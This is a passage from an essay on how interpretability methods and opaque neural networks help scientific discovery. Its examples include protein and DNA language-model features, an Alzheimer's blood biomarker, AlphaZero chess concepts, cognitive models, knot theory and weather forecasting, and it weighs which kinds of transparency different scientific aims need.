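A third feature led to a claim that would be new if confirmed. The feature responds to a family of bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these enzymes, Swiss-Prot marks binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium right next to the positions where the feature is active. Simon and Zou proposed that unlabelled enzymes with the same pattern of activity have binding sites in the corresponding places. They say this needs further validation. An experiment could test it by altering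 those positions and measuring whether the sugar still binds.

Most features matched no label, and some of these could lead to discoveries. Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 features and use the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.72. But a description can be accurate about what a feature responds to without showing that the pattern matters to the protein. A language model given existing database entries will also tend to describe features in terms biologists already use.

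*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports the same mixture in models that predict how well small antibodies withstand heat. Some of the models' features captured known stabilising factors, such as the disulfide bonds that hold parts of a protein together. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had characterised as stabilising, which the study presents as candidate stabilisers.

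### Features in random networks

A feature that is easy to interpret may owe little to what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and randomised networks, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder.

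A language model wrote an explanation of each feature. Using only that explanation, it then judged whether the words highlighted in new passages activated the feature. For the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained network new random values for a word each time it occurred, so that the values did not identify the word. The scores then fell almost to chance.

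A randomised network still responds consistently to each word, which may explain the result. An autoencoder can then find a feature that is active only on "river". The explanation "the word river" is correct and easy to confirm, although the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues leave the full explanation open, but they show with toy models that a random network can preserve patterns in its input.

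Their measure of how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words does distinguish the networks:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word *t*. With base-2 logarithms, a feature active only on "river" has *H* = 0, and a feature equally active on eight words has *H* = 3. In trained networks, *H* rose from early layers to late ones, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In randomised networks, the features did not become more complex in later layers, and *H* was generally lower.

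The result is evidence against a common way of scoring features, but Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained networks clearly come from learning. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on networks trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. The scores also separated trained from randomised networks better when the models were small.

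Simon and Zou ran a similar control by shuffling the weights of ESM-2. The shuffled network produced hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none that matched the more complex biological labels. Vocabulary size is one likely reason for the difference from Pythia. A single English word can stand for a specific idea, but proteins use only about twenty amino acids, and none of them is a binding site on its own. A feature that matches a binding site therefore has to combine information from several positions. Simon and Zou's model was also smaller than any that Heap and colleagues tested, so their result doesn't show what would happen with a large protein model.

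A feature that passes this control comes from training, but it may still reflect a quirk of the training data, as the COVID-19 networks' response to letters did.

### Viral DNA in bacterial genomes

Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. It learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life, without labels for genes or other elements. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers.

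The researchers usually started from a known biological concept and searched for features that were more active in DNA containing it. *Contrastive feature search* describes this as a concept-first method. The search found features for genes, for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for the shapes that parts of the resulting proteins take. The features for gene structure also worked on the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. These successes validate the method, but it can only find features for concepts biologists already have. A new discovery has to come from a feature that is active where nobody expected it.

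Viruses called phages infect bacteria, and some insert their DNA into the bacterium's genome, where it is known as a prophage. One of the model's features, 19746, was active on the known prophages in the *E. coli* genome and also on regions that geNomad, a standard program for finding viral DNA, had not labelled as phage. Some of these regions contained genes that prophages often carry, such as those for integrases, enzymes that insert DNA into a genome. Brixi and colleagues took this as a sign that interpretability could help biologists label genomes and find unexplored biological systems.

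Another of their tests points to a weakness in the feature as a detector. Bacteria keep short pieces of viral DNA, called spacers, between repeated sequences in their own genomes, as a record of past infections. The feature was active on the spacers and stayed active when the researchers replaced them with scrambled DNA. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages instead of memorising phage sequences. That may be right, but the scrambled DNA did not come from a virus, so the feature responds partly to the surrounding DNA.

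*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes the feature was active almost exactly where the prophages were, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for a small classifier trained on Evo 2's internal values and about 0.79 for geNomad. The regions where the feature and geNomad disagreed could still include real discoveries, but geNomad detected prophages better overall.

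In the same benchmark, Lindsey and colleagues trained simple classifiers on networks' internal values to distinguish fragments of phage DNA from fragments of bacterial DNA, using networks with random weights as a control. For a network called GENERanno, the score was 0.979 with trained weights and 0.418 with random ones, so training added a great deal, although even the random network's values were useful. To check whether the classifiers relied on simple statistics, the researchers shuffled the letters within each fragment, which destroys their order but keeps their proportions. All the tested models' scores fell to between 0 and 0.13, so the proportions alone explained little of their success.

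Lindsey and colleagues also searched for prophages that earlier researchers had missed. At least two models flagged each of 305 regions outside the known prophages. After examining the genes in these regions, the researchers classified 22 as likely phage, 92 as possible phage, and the other 191 as weak candidates, other mobile DNA or unlikely phage. One likely phage, in a bacterium called *Gordonia iterans*, had eight genes for building and packing the virus's head and ten for its tail. This is better evidence of something new than a single integrase gene, which other mobile DNA can also carry. But the candidates came from scanning the genomes with trained models, not from interpreting a feature. No one has shown that the 22 regions produce working viruses, and examining their genes can't show this.

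### DNA fragments in the blood

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on this kind of DNA and on DNA taken directly from cells. The training data also recorded methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then used Pleiades's internal values to train a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

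In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire then examined the system. Its researchers expected methylation to be the dominant signal because earlier research had linked it to the disease. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length.

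Part of this matches known biology. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, and a fragment from one spool and the short link beside it is typically 167 letters long. When Goodfire plotted Pleiades's internal values for fragments of different lengths, the values formed a smooth curve whose bending changed at particular lengths, including 167. Researchers already used fragment length to detect cancer, and the new claim was that it also helps detect Alzheimer's disease.

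Goodfire tested the claim without using the network. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They ran a selection procedure on 100 resamples of the training data, kept the 11 measures it chose in at least 90 of them, and combined these in a logistic regression. They then tested the regression on 25 people from a separate study, because with so many candidates and only 81 people in the training data, a good result on that data would have been weak evidence.

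The results below use the same measure as those for Deep Patient, on which guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

| Measures used | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The first interval lies above 0.5, so the test gives some evidence that fragment length predicts the disease. The evidence that length is a better signal than methylation is weaker, because the intervals overlap widely. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. "Promising pilot study" would be a better description, and Goodfire's own report says that validation in larger groups is under way.

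The researchers also tested the classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. They suggest the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had picked up a quirk in how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would probably fail on Parkinson's patients too. The result on the 25 people from the other study is better evidence against such a quirk, because their samples were collected separately.

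Even a much larger test of the same kind would show only that fragment length predicts the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that length might track the disease process or might be correlated with something else, and that it would take experiments to find out which. For example, the disease might change which cells die, or patients might take drugs that affect how DNA breaks up.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

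DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal values. If **z** is the list of internal values for a position and **v** is the direction, then **v** · **z** measures how strongly the concept is present. For each concept, they looked for the solution to this problem:

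minimise ‖**v**‖₁, subject to the concept's constraints

For a concept found in single positions, the constraints can require **v** · **z** to be larger for positions with the concept than for positions without it. Minimising ‖**v**‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v**, pushes most entries to zero, so the concept involves few internal values. Schut and colleagues were mainly interested in concepts that lead to plans, so they also used the lines of play that AlphaZero searches before it moves.

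They then kept only the concepts that passed two tests, one for novelty and one for teachability. Each concept had to contain information present in the internal values for AlphaZero's games but absent from those for human games. It also had to help another AI agent that didn't already have it. The first test compares AlphaZero's games with a collection of human games, so a concept could pass even if some players know it but didn't use it in those games.

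For each remaining concept, the researchers picked positions that illustrated it. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side. Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, tried such positions before and after studying AlphaZero's moves. All four found its moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

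This is some evidence that people can learn at least some of a superhuman system's concepts. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles, and the familiarity of those ideas may explain why experts could grasp them. But the study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than games won, although agreeing with a much stronger player probably helps a player win.

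Chess is also an unusually favourable case because its rules completely determine which positions are winning. AlphaZero learned by playing under those rules, so its training games could not contain anything like the misleading letters on the X-rays. But a biologist who extracts a concept from Pleiades has to find out whether it applies to patients or only to a particular set of blood samples.

The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, without the vectors or a verbal explanation of the concepts, and worked out the ideas themselves. Examining the network was a way to choose which positions and moves to show them.

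### Choosing what to test

Goodfire likewise looked inside a network to decide what to investigate, and calls the benefit "hypothesis triage". Suppose a laboratory can test 10 of 1,000 possible signals of a disease, and 10 of the 1,000 are real. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.1 real signals on average. If examining a network narrows the list to 50 signals that include 5 of the real ones, it will find 1 on average. The laboratory still has to run the 10 tests, because examining the network doesn't reveal which 5 are real.

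A simpler method might narrow the list just as well. Goodfire's final classifier doesn't use Pleiades, so anyone who had thought of measuring fragment length in these patients could have built it. Cancer research gave people a reason to think of it, but Pleiades gave Goodfire a reason to try it first, even though the literature on Alzheimer's disease pointed to methylation. That was useful, but it is hard to say how useful without knowing how many other ideas drawn from networks have failed.

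A fair test would run the same number of laboratory experiments on hypotheses from a network's features and on hypotheses from the best simpler method, then count how many of each were true. Lindsey and colleagues came closest to this by comparing Evo 2's phage feature with geNomad, and geNomad did better. For chess, the test would need a second group of grandmasters, who studied positions chosen only because AlphaZero's move surprised strong players. If they improved as much as the first group, the vectors would have added nothing to what grandmasters could learn from the moves alone.

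## Can a model that stays opaque still teach us about the phenomenon?

If grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's ideas from its moves alone, scientists may also be able to learn from models without looking inside them. The philosopher Eamon Duede defends a view of this kind in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), arguing that opacity is a problem mainly when scientists treat a network's output as a claim that needs justification, such as when they propose it as knowledge or base a high-stakes decision on it.

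Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people find out whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and chemists could test the idea without a theory of dreams. Duede thinks scientists can use opaque networks in the same way, as long as they use them only for discovery. He requires less of a network than Sullivan does, because once scientists have tested the idea by other means, their argument for it no longer has to rely on the network.

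### How much is left to explain

A theory of how people value gambles may predict badly because it is missing something, or because people differ too much for any theory to do better. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, separate the two by estimating the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. They define a theory's completeness as

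completeness = (*E*_naive − *E*_theory) / (*E*_naive − *E*_best)

Each *E* is an average error on new cases. The naive rule is a crude guess that makes no use of the theory.

In their data, 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes. For each lottery, a student reported the smallest sure payment they would prefer to it. The naive rule predicts that this payment equals the lottery's average winnings, which is 50 francs for an even chance of 100 francs or nothing. Expected utility theory allows for a prize's value to grow more slowly than its size, so that 100 francs can be worth less than twice as much as 50. Cumulative prospect theory also allows for people to treat losses differently from gains and to misjudge probabilities. With the parameters that fit these data best, it implies that people treat a 5% chance roughly like a 10% chance, and an even chance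 like one in three.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best possible prediction with a lookup table, which uses the average of other students' answers to a lottery to predict a student's answer to the same lottery.

| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
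| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 0.95. Its error is still large, but most of it comes from students valuing the same lottery differently, so a better formula based on the prizes and probabilities could hardly reduce it. More information about the students could reduce the error further. When the researchers sorted students into three groups by their answers to a few lotteries and predicted each group separately, the table's error was only about 55.

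Their study of invented coin flips had the opposite result. People made up sequences of eight flips that were meant to look random, and the researchers predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. Always giving heads a 50% chance has an error of 0.25. The better of two existing theories, both of which say that people switch too often between heads and tails, had an error of 0.2492. Even a table with a row for each of the 128 possible openings only reached 0.2441, so the theory captured about 14% of what was predictable. A table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips captured about 60%, so much of what the theory missed can be predicted from that simple count.

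Anyone can read a lookup table, but the measurement uses only the table's error, so an opaque network can replace it. Researchers need such a substitute when few inputs repeat, because each row of the table then has too little data. If the network predicts less accurately than is possible, the theory will look more complete than it is.

A high score can also mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness. Researchers generate random patterns of answers, fit the theory to each one, and divide its average error by that of a naive rule. A theory that can fit every pattern scores 0, and one that does no better than the naive rule scores 1. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports that prospect theory scores only 0.28 on two-outcome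 lotteries, so its good fit there could simply reflect flexibility. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version of completeness that penalises a theory for the full range of predictions it allows, instead of scoring only the version that fits best.

The network's advantage over a theory can also be misleading. Liang reports that algorithms predicted people's attitudes to risk better than economic theories did within one set of data, but worse when they had to extrapolate to different lotteries. Part of what such an algorithm captures may be specific to its training data. Judged against the COVID-19 networks described earlier, radiologists' knowledge of how the disease looks in the lungs would have seemed seriously incomplete, although much of what it lacked was information about how the images had been collected.

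Completeness therefore falls outside the use Duede considers safe, because the model's accuracy is itself the evidence. Researchers can rely on that evidence without knowing how the model computes its predictions, but they need to know where the data came from and whether the model is also accurate on other data.

### Where a theory goes wrong

Completeness is a single number, so it can show that a theory misses something but not what it misses. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used an accurate network to find the cases that a theory got wrong. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions on whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. They used the roughly 15 million in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

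Their theory gives each group a value:

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σ *λ*ₘ*f*ₘ

Here *l*ᵢ is the number of members of type *i*, such as girls, doctors or dogs, and *u*ᵢ is how much people value each one. *f*ₘ is 1 if a moral principle applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ*ₘ is the principle's weight. The model started with two principles. One counted against a group if the car had to swerve to save it, and the other if its members were crossing illegally. People are more likely to save a group the more its value exceeds the other group's.

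The theory has 22 parameters, each with a clear meaning. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same dilemmas. The theory predicted better with little data, but the network overtook it as the data grew, which meant the theory was missing something systematic.

Psychologists usually look for what a theory is missing by examining the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. In a very large dataset, many of those cases are flukes. Suppose 100 people judge each of a million dilemmas, and in every dilemma 60% of the population would save the group on the left. By chance alone, the recorded share will be off by more than 20 percentage points in some dilemmas. If the theory's predictions were really wrong by 10 points in a few hundred dilemmas, those errors could be hard to spot among the flukes.

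Let *f* be the true answer, *y* the recorded answer, *t* the theory's prediction and *h* the network's. If the noise in the recorded answers has variance σ², then

E[(*y* − *t*)²] = E[(*f* − *t*)²] + σ²

E[(*h* − *t*)²] = E[(*f* − *t*)²] + 2E[(*f* − *t*)(*h* − *f*)] + E[(*h* − *f*)²]

The researchers want to know *f* − *t*, the theory's real errors. Comparing the theory with the data adds noise that collecting more dilemmas doesn't reduce. Comparing the theory with the network adds the network's own errors, which tend to shrink as the data grow because the network learns about each dilemma from similar ones. Agrawal and colleagues recommend checking the theory against the network instead of the data once the last two terms of the second equation add up to less than σ². They call the method scientific regret minimisation because it focuses on avoidable errors.

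Their condition isn't quite sufficient. If the network made exactly the same mistakes as the theory, the last two terms would add up to a negative number, which is less than σ², but the comparison would reveal no mistakes. In practice they waited until the network predicted better than the theory, which excludes this extreme case but not the possibility that the two share some mistakes.

The largest gap between theory and data shows how the method works. A car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, more than 99% of 649 participants let the car kill the people. The theory and the network both strongly predicted the opposite, so Agrawal and colleagues attributed the gap to noise. If most people would save the humans, chance in sampling can't plausibly explain the result, so a recording fault seems more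 likely. But the network would also smooth over a real exception that occurred in only one dilemma, so its prediction is weaker evidence of a fault than the fact that people rarely value cats above children.

Agrawal and colleagues revised the theory by comparing it with the network, adding principles about how the two groups differ, for example in age or sex. These additions closed much of the gap in accuracy. The comparison also suggested three more specific patterns, which they call criminal dehumanisation, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility. They report that all three held up in preregistered experiments, for which researchers record their plans before collecting data. This fits Duede's argument well, because the researchers used only the network's predictions and the evidence for the three patterns came from new participants.

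Liang describes economists using the same logic. In a simple theory of how people play an unfamiliar game, each player assumes that the opponent will choose at random and picks the action with the highest average payoff. Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games in which an algorithm predicted people's choices correctly and this theory didn't, and saw that the players were avoiding risk. For example, an action that pays 0, 0 or 100 depending on the opponent's move has a higher average payoff than one that always pays 30, but a cautious player would take the 30. With risk aversion added, the theory predicted as well as the algorithm and continued to predict well in new games.

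They also trained an algorithm to recognise games on which the original theory would fail, used it to design new games of that kind, and had people play them. The theory did predict the players' choices badly. If the algorithm had been wrong, those choices would have shown it.

### Centaur as a theory and as a critic

Centaur is a much broader model of human choices. Its builders further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, on Psych-101, a dataset of people's behaviour in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) call it "a foundation model of human cognition" in *Centaur*. A critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), acknowledges that the model does remarkably well on a benchmark its builders designed to test how well models predict human behaviour.

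According to the critique, Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and take its success in reproducing behaviour as a sign that it is aligned with the mechanisms of human thought. The critique raises theoretical concerns about this interpretation. The orbit experiments described earlier give one reason to share those concerns, since the network that predicted orbits best had a worse representation of the underlying forces. A language model's training data may also include descriptions of famous experiments. The model could then predict that people will make a certain error because a textbook describes it, without making the error for the same reason people do.

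Defenders of Centaur could reply that a unified theory of cognition would have to predict behaviour in every kind of task, so building a model that does so is progress. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also attributes to them a similar claim, that such a model is a crucial step towards a unified theory. The objection about mechanisms doesn't refute this weaker claim. But a model could meet this requirement of a unified theory without explaining how people think.

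Another reply is to use Centaur differently, as a tool for improving theories that people can read. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) takes this approach, conceding that highly predictive models of behaviour "offer limited insight into the underlying cognitive mechanisms". It automates the method that Agrawal and colleagues used. Centaur's predictions are used to find gaps in a readable model, and a second language model revises that model to fill them. The conference version, *Automated scientific minimization of regret for cognitive modeling*, tested this on a task in which people choose between options with several attributes. It reports that the revised models were still interpretable and predicted behaviour at the noise ceiling, the limit that randomness in people's choices places on any model.

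A readable model at the noise ceiling is a better candidate for an explanation than Centaur is, because psychologists can see how it describes people's thinking. But that description could still be false. A language model that keeps revising a formula until the formula predicts well may arrive at a very flexible one, and two formulas that describe different mental processes may predict the same choices. Measuring the formula's restrictiveness would address the first worry. To address the second, psychologists would have to find a task in which the two processes lead to different choices and test people on it.

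### Judges and defendants' faces

Researchers can also use a network to form a hypothesis where no theory exists. In both uses so far, they started with a theory and looked for its faults. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how American judges decide whether a defendant should await trial in jail. It found that an algorithm given only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in their decisions.

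The phenomenon here is the behaviour of judges, not the character of defendants. The algorithm's success suggested that something visible in defendants' faces was related to judges' decisions, but did not show what it was. A saliency map might have highlighted a cheek without showing what about the cheek mattered.

Ludwig and Mullainathan turned the algorithm's predictions into something people could describe. Using a second network that generates realistic faces, they calculated how to change a face to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. This resembles the method that produced pictures of dumbbells with arms attached, except that the generator keeps the result looking like a face. They then showed people pairs of generated faces that differed mainly in predicted risk and asked what differences they saw. According to Bocconi University, more than 30% of participants mentioned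 how well groomed the faces were.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with pairs that differed in predicted risk but not in grooming, and identified a second feature, "heavy-faced". Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed or heavy-faced.

A lead from this procedure could be wrong because the generator changed details that the algorithm ignores, or because people commented on a difference unrelated to the prediction. Checking the named features against the judges' actual decisions guards against both errors. Ludwig and Mullainathan also report that neither demographics, such as race, nor existing psychological research explains the two features, and that ordinary people and experts didn't already know about them, even tacitly.

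The check protects less well against mistakes about causes. Judges may be responding to a tidy appearance itself, or to a job and a stable home, which defendants who look tidy in a mug shot may be more likely to have. Knowing every weight in the algorithm wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the algorithm was trained only on photographs and decisions. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving judges the same case files with different photographs attached.

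### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a hypothesis can be put to the strongest possible test, which is proof. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians classify knots by quantities that don't change when the string is moved without being cut. One is the signature, σ, a whole number that comes from algebra. Others are geometric, because the space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry with measurable lengths and volumes.

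A team of mathematicians and DeepMind researchers suspected an undiscovered connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021, *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*). They trained a network to predict the signature, an algebraic quantity, from a set of geometric measurements. The network was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%.

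They then calculated how strongly the network's error *L* depended on each input *x*ᵢ, averaging over all *N* knots in a dataset:

*r*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σ |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Three inputs stood out, and a new network trained on those three alone did as well as the original. They describe a doughnut-shaped surface surrounding the knot, which unrolls into a parallelogram. One side is a real number λ and the other a complex number μ, whose real and imaginary parts were separate inputs. The mathematicians combined the three into a quantity they called the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle:

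slope = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

A straight-line model based on the slope alone was also right 78% of the time. The signature is roughly half the slope. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The stevedore knot has a λ of 3.928 and a μ of 0.724 + 1.016*i*, so its slope is about 1.83. Its signature is 0. The knot 12a52 has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8.

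The team first conjectured that the gap between 2σ and the slope could never exceed a fixed multiple of the knot's hyperbolic volume, plus a constant. Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The mathematicians found counterexamples among about 36,000 knots that they had built from braids in order to test it. They then proved a revised version:

|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* · vol / inj³

Here *c* is a constant, vol is the volume, and inj is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops. The proof constructs a surface whose edge is the knot and uses an older theorem to calculate the signature from that surface. The proof explains why the two quantities are related and doesn't use the network.

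In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) thinks the network's part in this was small. The network showed that the signature was predictable and that three inputs mattered. People chose the measurements, defined the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis thinks ordinary statistics would probably have done as well, because there were about a dozen inputs, millions of examples and such a simple relationship.

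Davis gives deep learning more credit for the team's other result, in a branch of algebra called representation theory. The inputs were graphs, some with hundreds of thousands of nodes. Attribution showed that certain edges mattered more than the mathematicians had expected, which led them to a new way of dividing up the graphs and then to a theorem. Older statistical methods would not have handled inputs of that size well, so this is a better example of an opaque model helping people find something they might otherwise have missed.

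### Where independent tests help

None of these projects required anyone to explain what a network's individual units did, which supports Duede. But they did require some knowledge of how the network's predictions depended on its inputs. If the mathematicians had known only that their network was right 78% of the time, they would have had evidence of a connection but no idea which measurements to combine. Ludwig and Mullainathan needed to know how the prediction changed as a face changed. Räz and Beisbart would count knowledge of which features a network uses as part of understanding it, so these cases don't show that scientists can do without any understanding of their models.

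The knot project shows both how an independent test works and how it can fail. People, not the network, proposed the first conjecture, and it survived tests on more than two million knots because those datasets contained few or no knots that violate it. Someone had to search deliberately for unusual knots to find a counterexample. Psychologists face the same difficulty but have no prospect of a proof. A preregistered experiment protects them from mistaking chance patterns in the original data for real ones, but it covers only the situations they thought to include.

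Duede's argument also applies to how people use a model, so the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another. Ludwig and Mullainathan used theirs to propose hypotheses about judges, and a false hypothesis would have wasted some research time. If a court used the model to recommend who should go to jail, its output would become the basis of the decision, and the court could jail a defendant for looking untidy in a photograph before anyone had checked which features affected the output.

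## Which scientific aims need which kind of transparency?

A court and a psychologist could use the same network and need to know different things about it. Creel thinks scientific goals differ in the same way, and argues that making a system fully transparent would take knowledge of its algorithm, its code and its runs, but that one of these can be enough for a particular goal. Gambhir and colleagues map goals in physics by how much interpretability and how much explainability each one needs. On their map, fast substitutes for simulations need little interpretability but a lot of explainability, and discoveries need a lot of both. They leave the corner for low interpretability and low explainability empty, because they think every scientific goal needs at least one of the two.

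The two schemes overlap only partly. Creel's three kinds of transparency all concern the program, whereas Gambhir and colleagues use "explainability" for the model's relation to existing physics. Their "interpretability" covers most of Creel's three kinds at once, so their map can't show which of the three a goal needs.

Weather prediction is a useful test of both schemes because scientists use the same networks for several aims. They typically train these networks on about forty years of weather data. Given the state of the atmosphere, a network predicts the state some hours later, and it forecasts further ahead by taking its own output as the next input.

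### Forecasting

A forecaster mainly needs a record of how earlier predictions turned out. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) provides one for tropical cyclones, comparing forecasts of 2025 storms from a learned model, FGN, with those from the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each system produced 49 versions of every forecast to show the range of possible outcomes. The researchers placed a smooth bump of probability around each predicted position, added up the bumps, and checked how high the total was where the storm went. FGN did better for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. The average scores imply that the probability it gave to the true position was typically about two and a half times that of the physics-based system.

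FGN's strongest winds were too weak, however, while the physics-based system's average error stayed below 10%. A forecaster could take account of both results without knowing anything about FGN's algorithm or code. Run transparency is more useful from day to day, since a good model will produce a bad forecast from faulty starting conditions. The comparison included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so it doesn't show how often FGN predicts cyclones that never form, which matters to forecasters.

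A track record is least helpful for the rarest storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, another learned model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Chalumeau and colleagues cite two other evaluations. One found that physics-based forecasts were better for record-breaking weather, and the other found that learned models had serious shortcomings on severe cyclones. These failures raised the concern that learned models depend on conditions common in their training data. Most of the evidence comes from models that give a single forecast, whereas FGN gives a range.

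Functional transparency would help forecasters because, if they knew the rule a network followed, they could judge whether it would still hold in a storm stronger than any in the training data. With a physics-based model, they know many of the equations and have reasons to expect them to hold in strong storms too. With a learned model, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the model predicts the strongest storms when similar ones are left out of its training data.

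### Replacing a slow simulation

Gambhir and colleagues want a network that imitates a simulation to be explainable, meaning that physicists know in physical terms where the network fails. This explainability isn't one of Creel's transparencies. Physicists gain it by running the network and the simulation side by side.

The comparison has to cover the quantity the user cares about. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how learned weather models respond to tiny disturbances. In physics-based simulations, a very small disturbance grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The smaller it is, the faster it grows at first, which the researchers call the butterfly effect. In the version of Pangu-Weather that predicts 24 hours at a time, small disturbances grow slowly, at a rate that doesn't depend on their size.

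The difference matters to anyone studying how far ahead people could ever predict the weather. If an error grows as e^(λ*t*), making the initial error ten times smaller always adds ln(10)/λ days of useful forecast, so better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. If smaller errors grow faster, each improvement adds less. For example, successive improvements might add 5 days, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, which could never total more than 10. A researcher relying on the 24-hour network would conclude that no such limit exists. The network is a good substitute for a simulation for forecasting next week's weather, but a poor one for studying the limits of prediction.

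### Detecting errors

The kind of transparency that helps to find an error depends on where the error is, so none of the three kinds can be ruled out in advance. Creel adds that access to the program is more important because scientists often have no other way to check a computer's result.

Particle physics is an extreme case. According to 2015 figures cited by Creel, the Large Hadron Collider's computers kept only 100 of the 600 million collision events detected each second. Physicists were considering using neural networks for this selection, and some called the prospect "a nightmare" because they could no longer reconstruct why the system had kept one event and discarded another.

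Comparing a weather model's forecasts with the actual weather reveals its mistakes. But if the selection program discards signs of a new particle, that evidence is lost, and the remaining data may look normal. Keeping a few events at random would help catch common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the new particle appears in one event in a billion, or about once every 1.7 seconds. A random sample of ten events a second would include one such event about every three years of continuous running.

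Physicists can also feed the program simulated events and count how many it keeps, but they can only simulate particles they have thought of. This makes functional transparency unusually valuable, because someone who knows the selection rule can ask what kinds of event it would reject, including kinds nobody has simulated. Run transparency matters too, because physicists can't repeat last year's selection on the discarded events and need a record of which version of the program ran and what state the detector was in.

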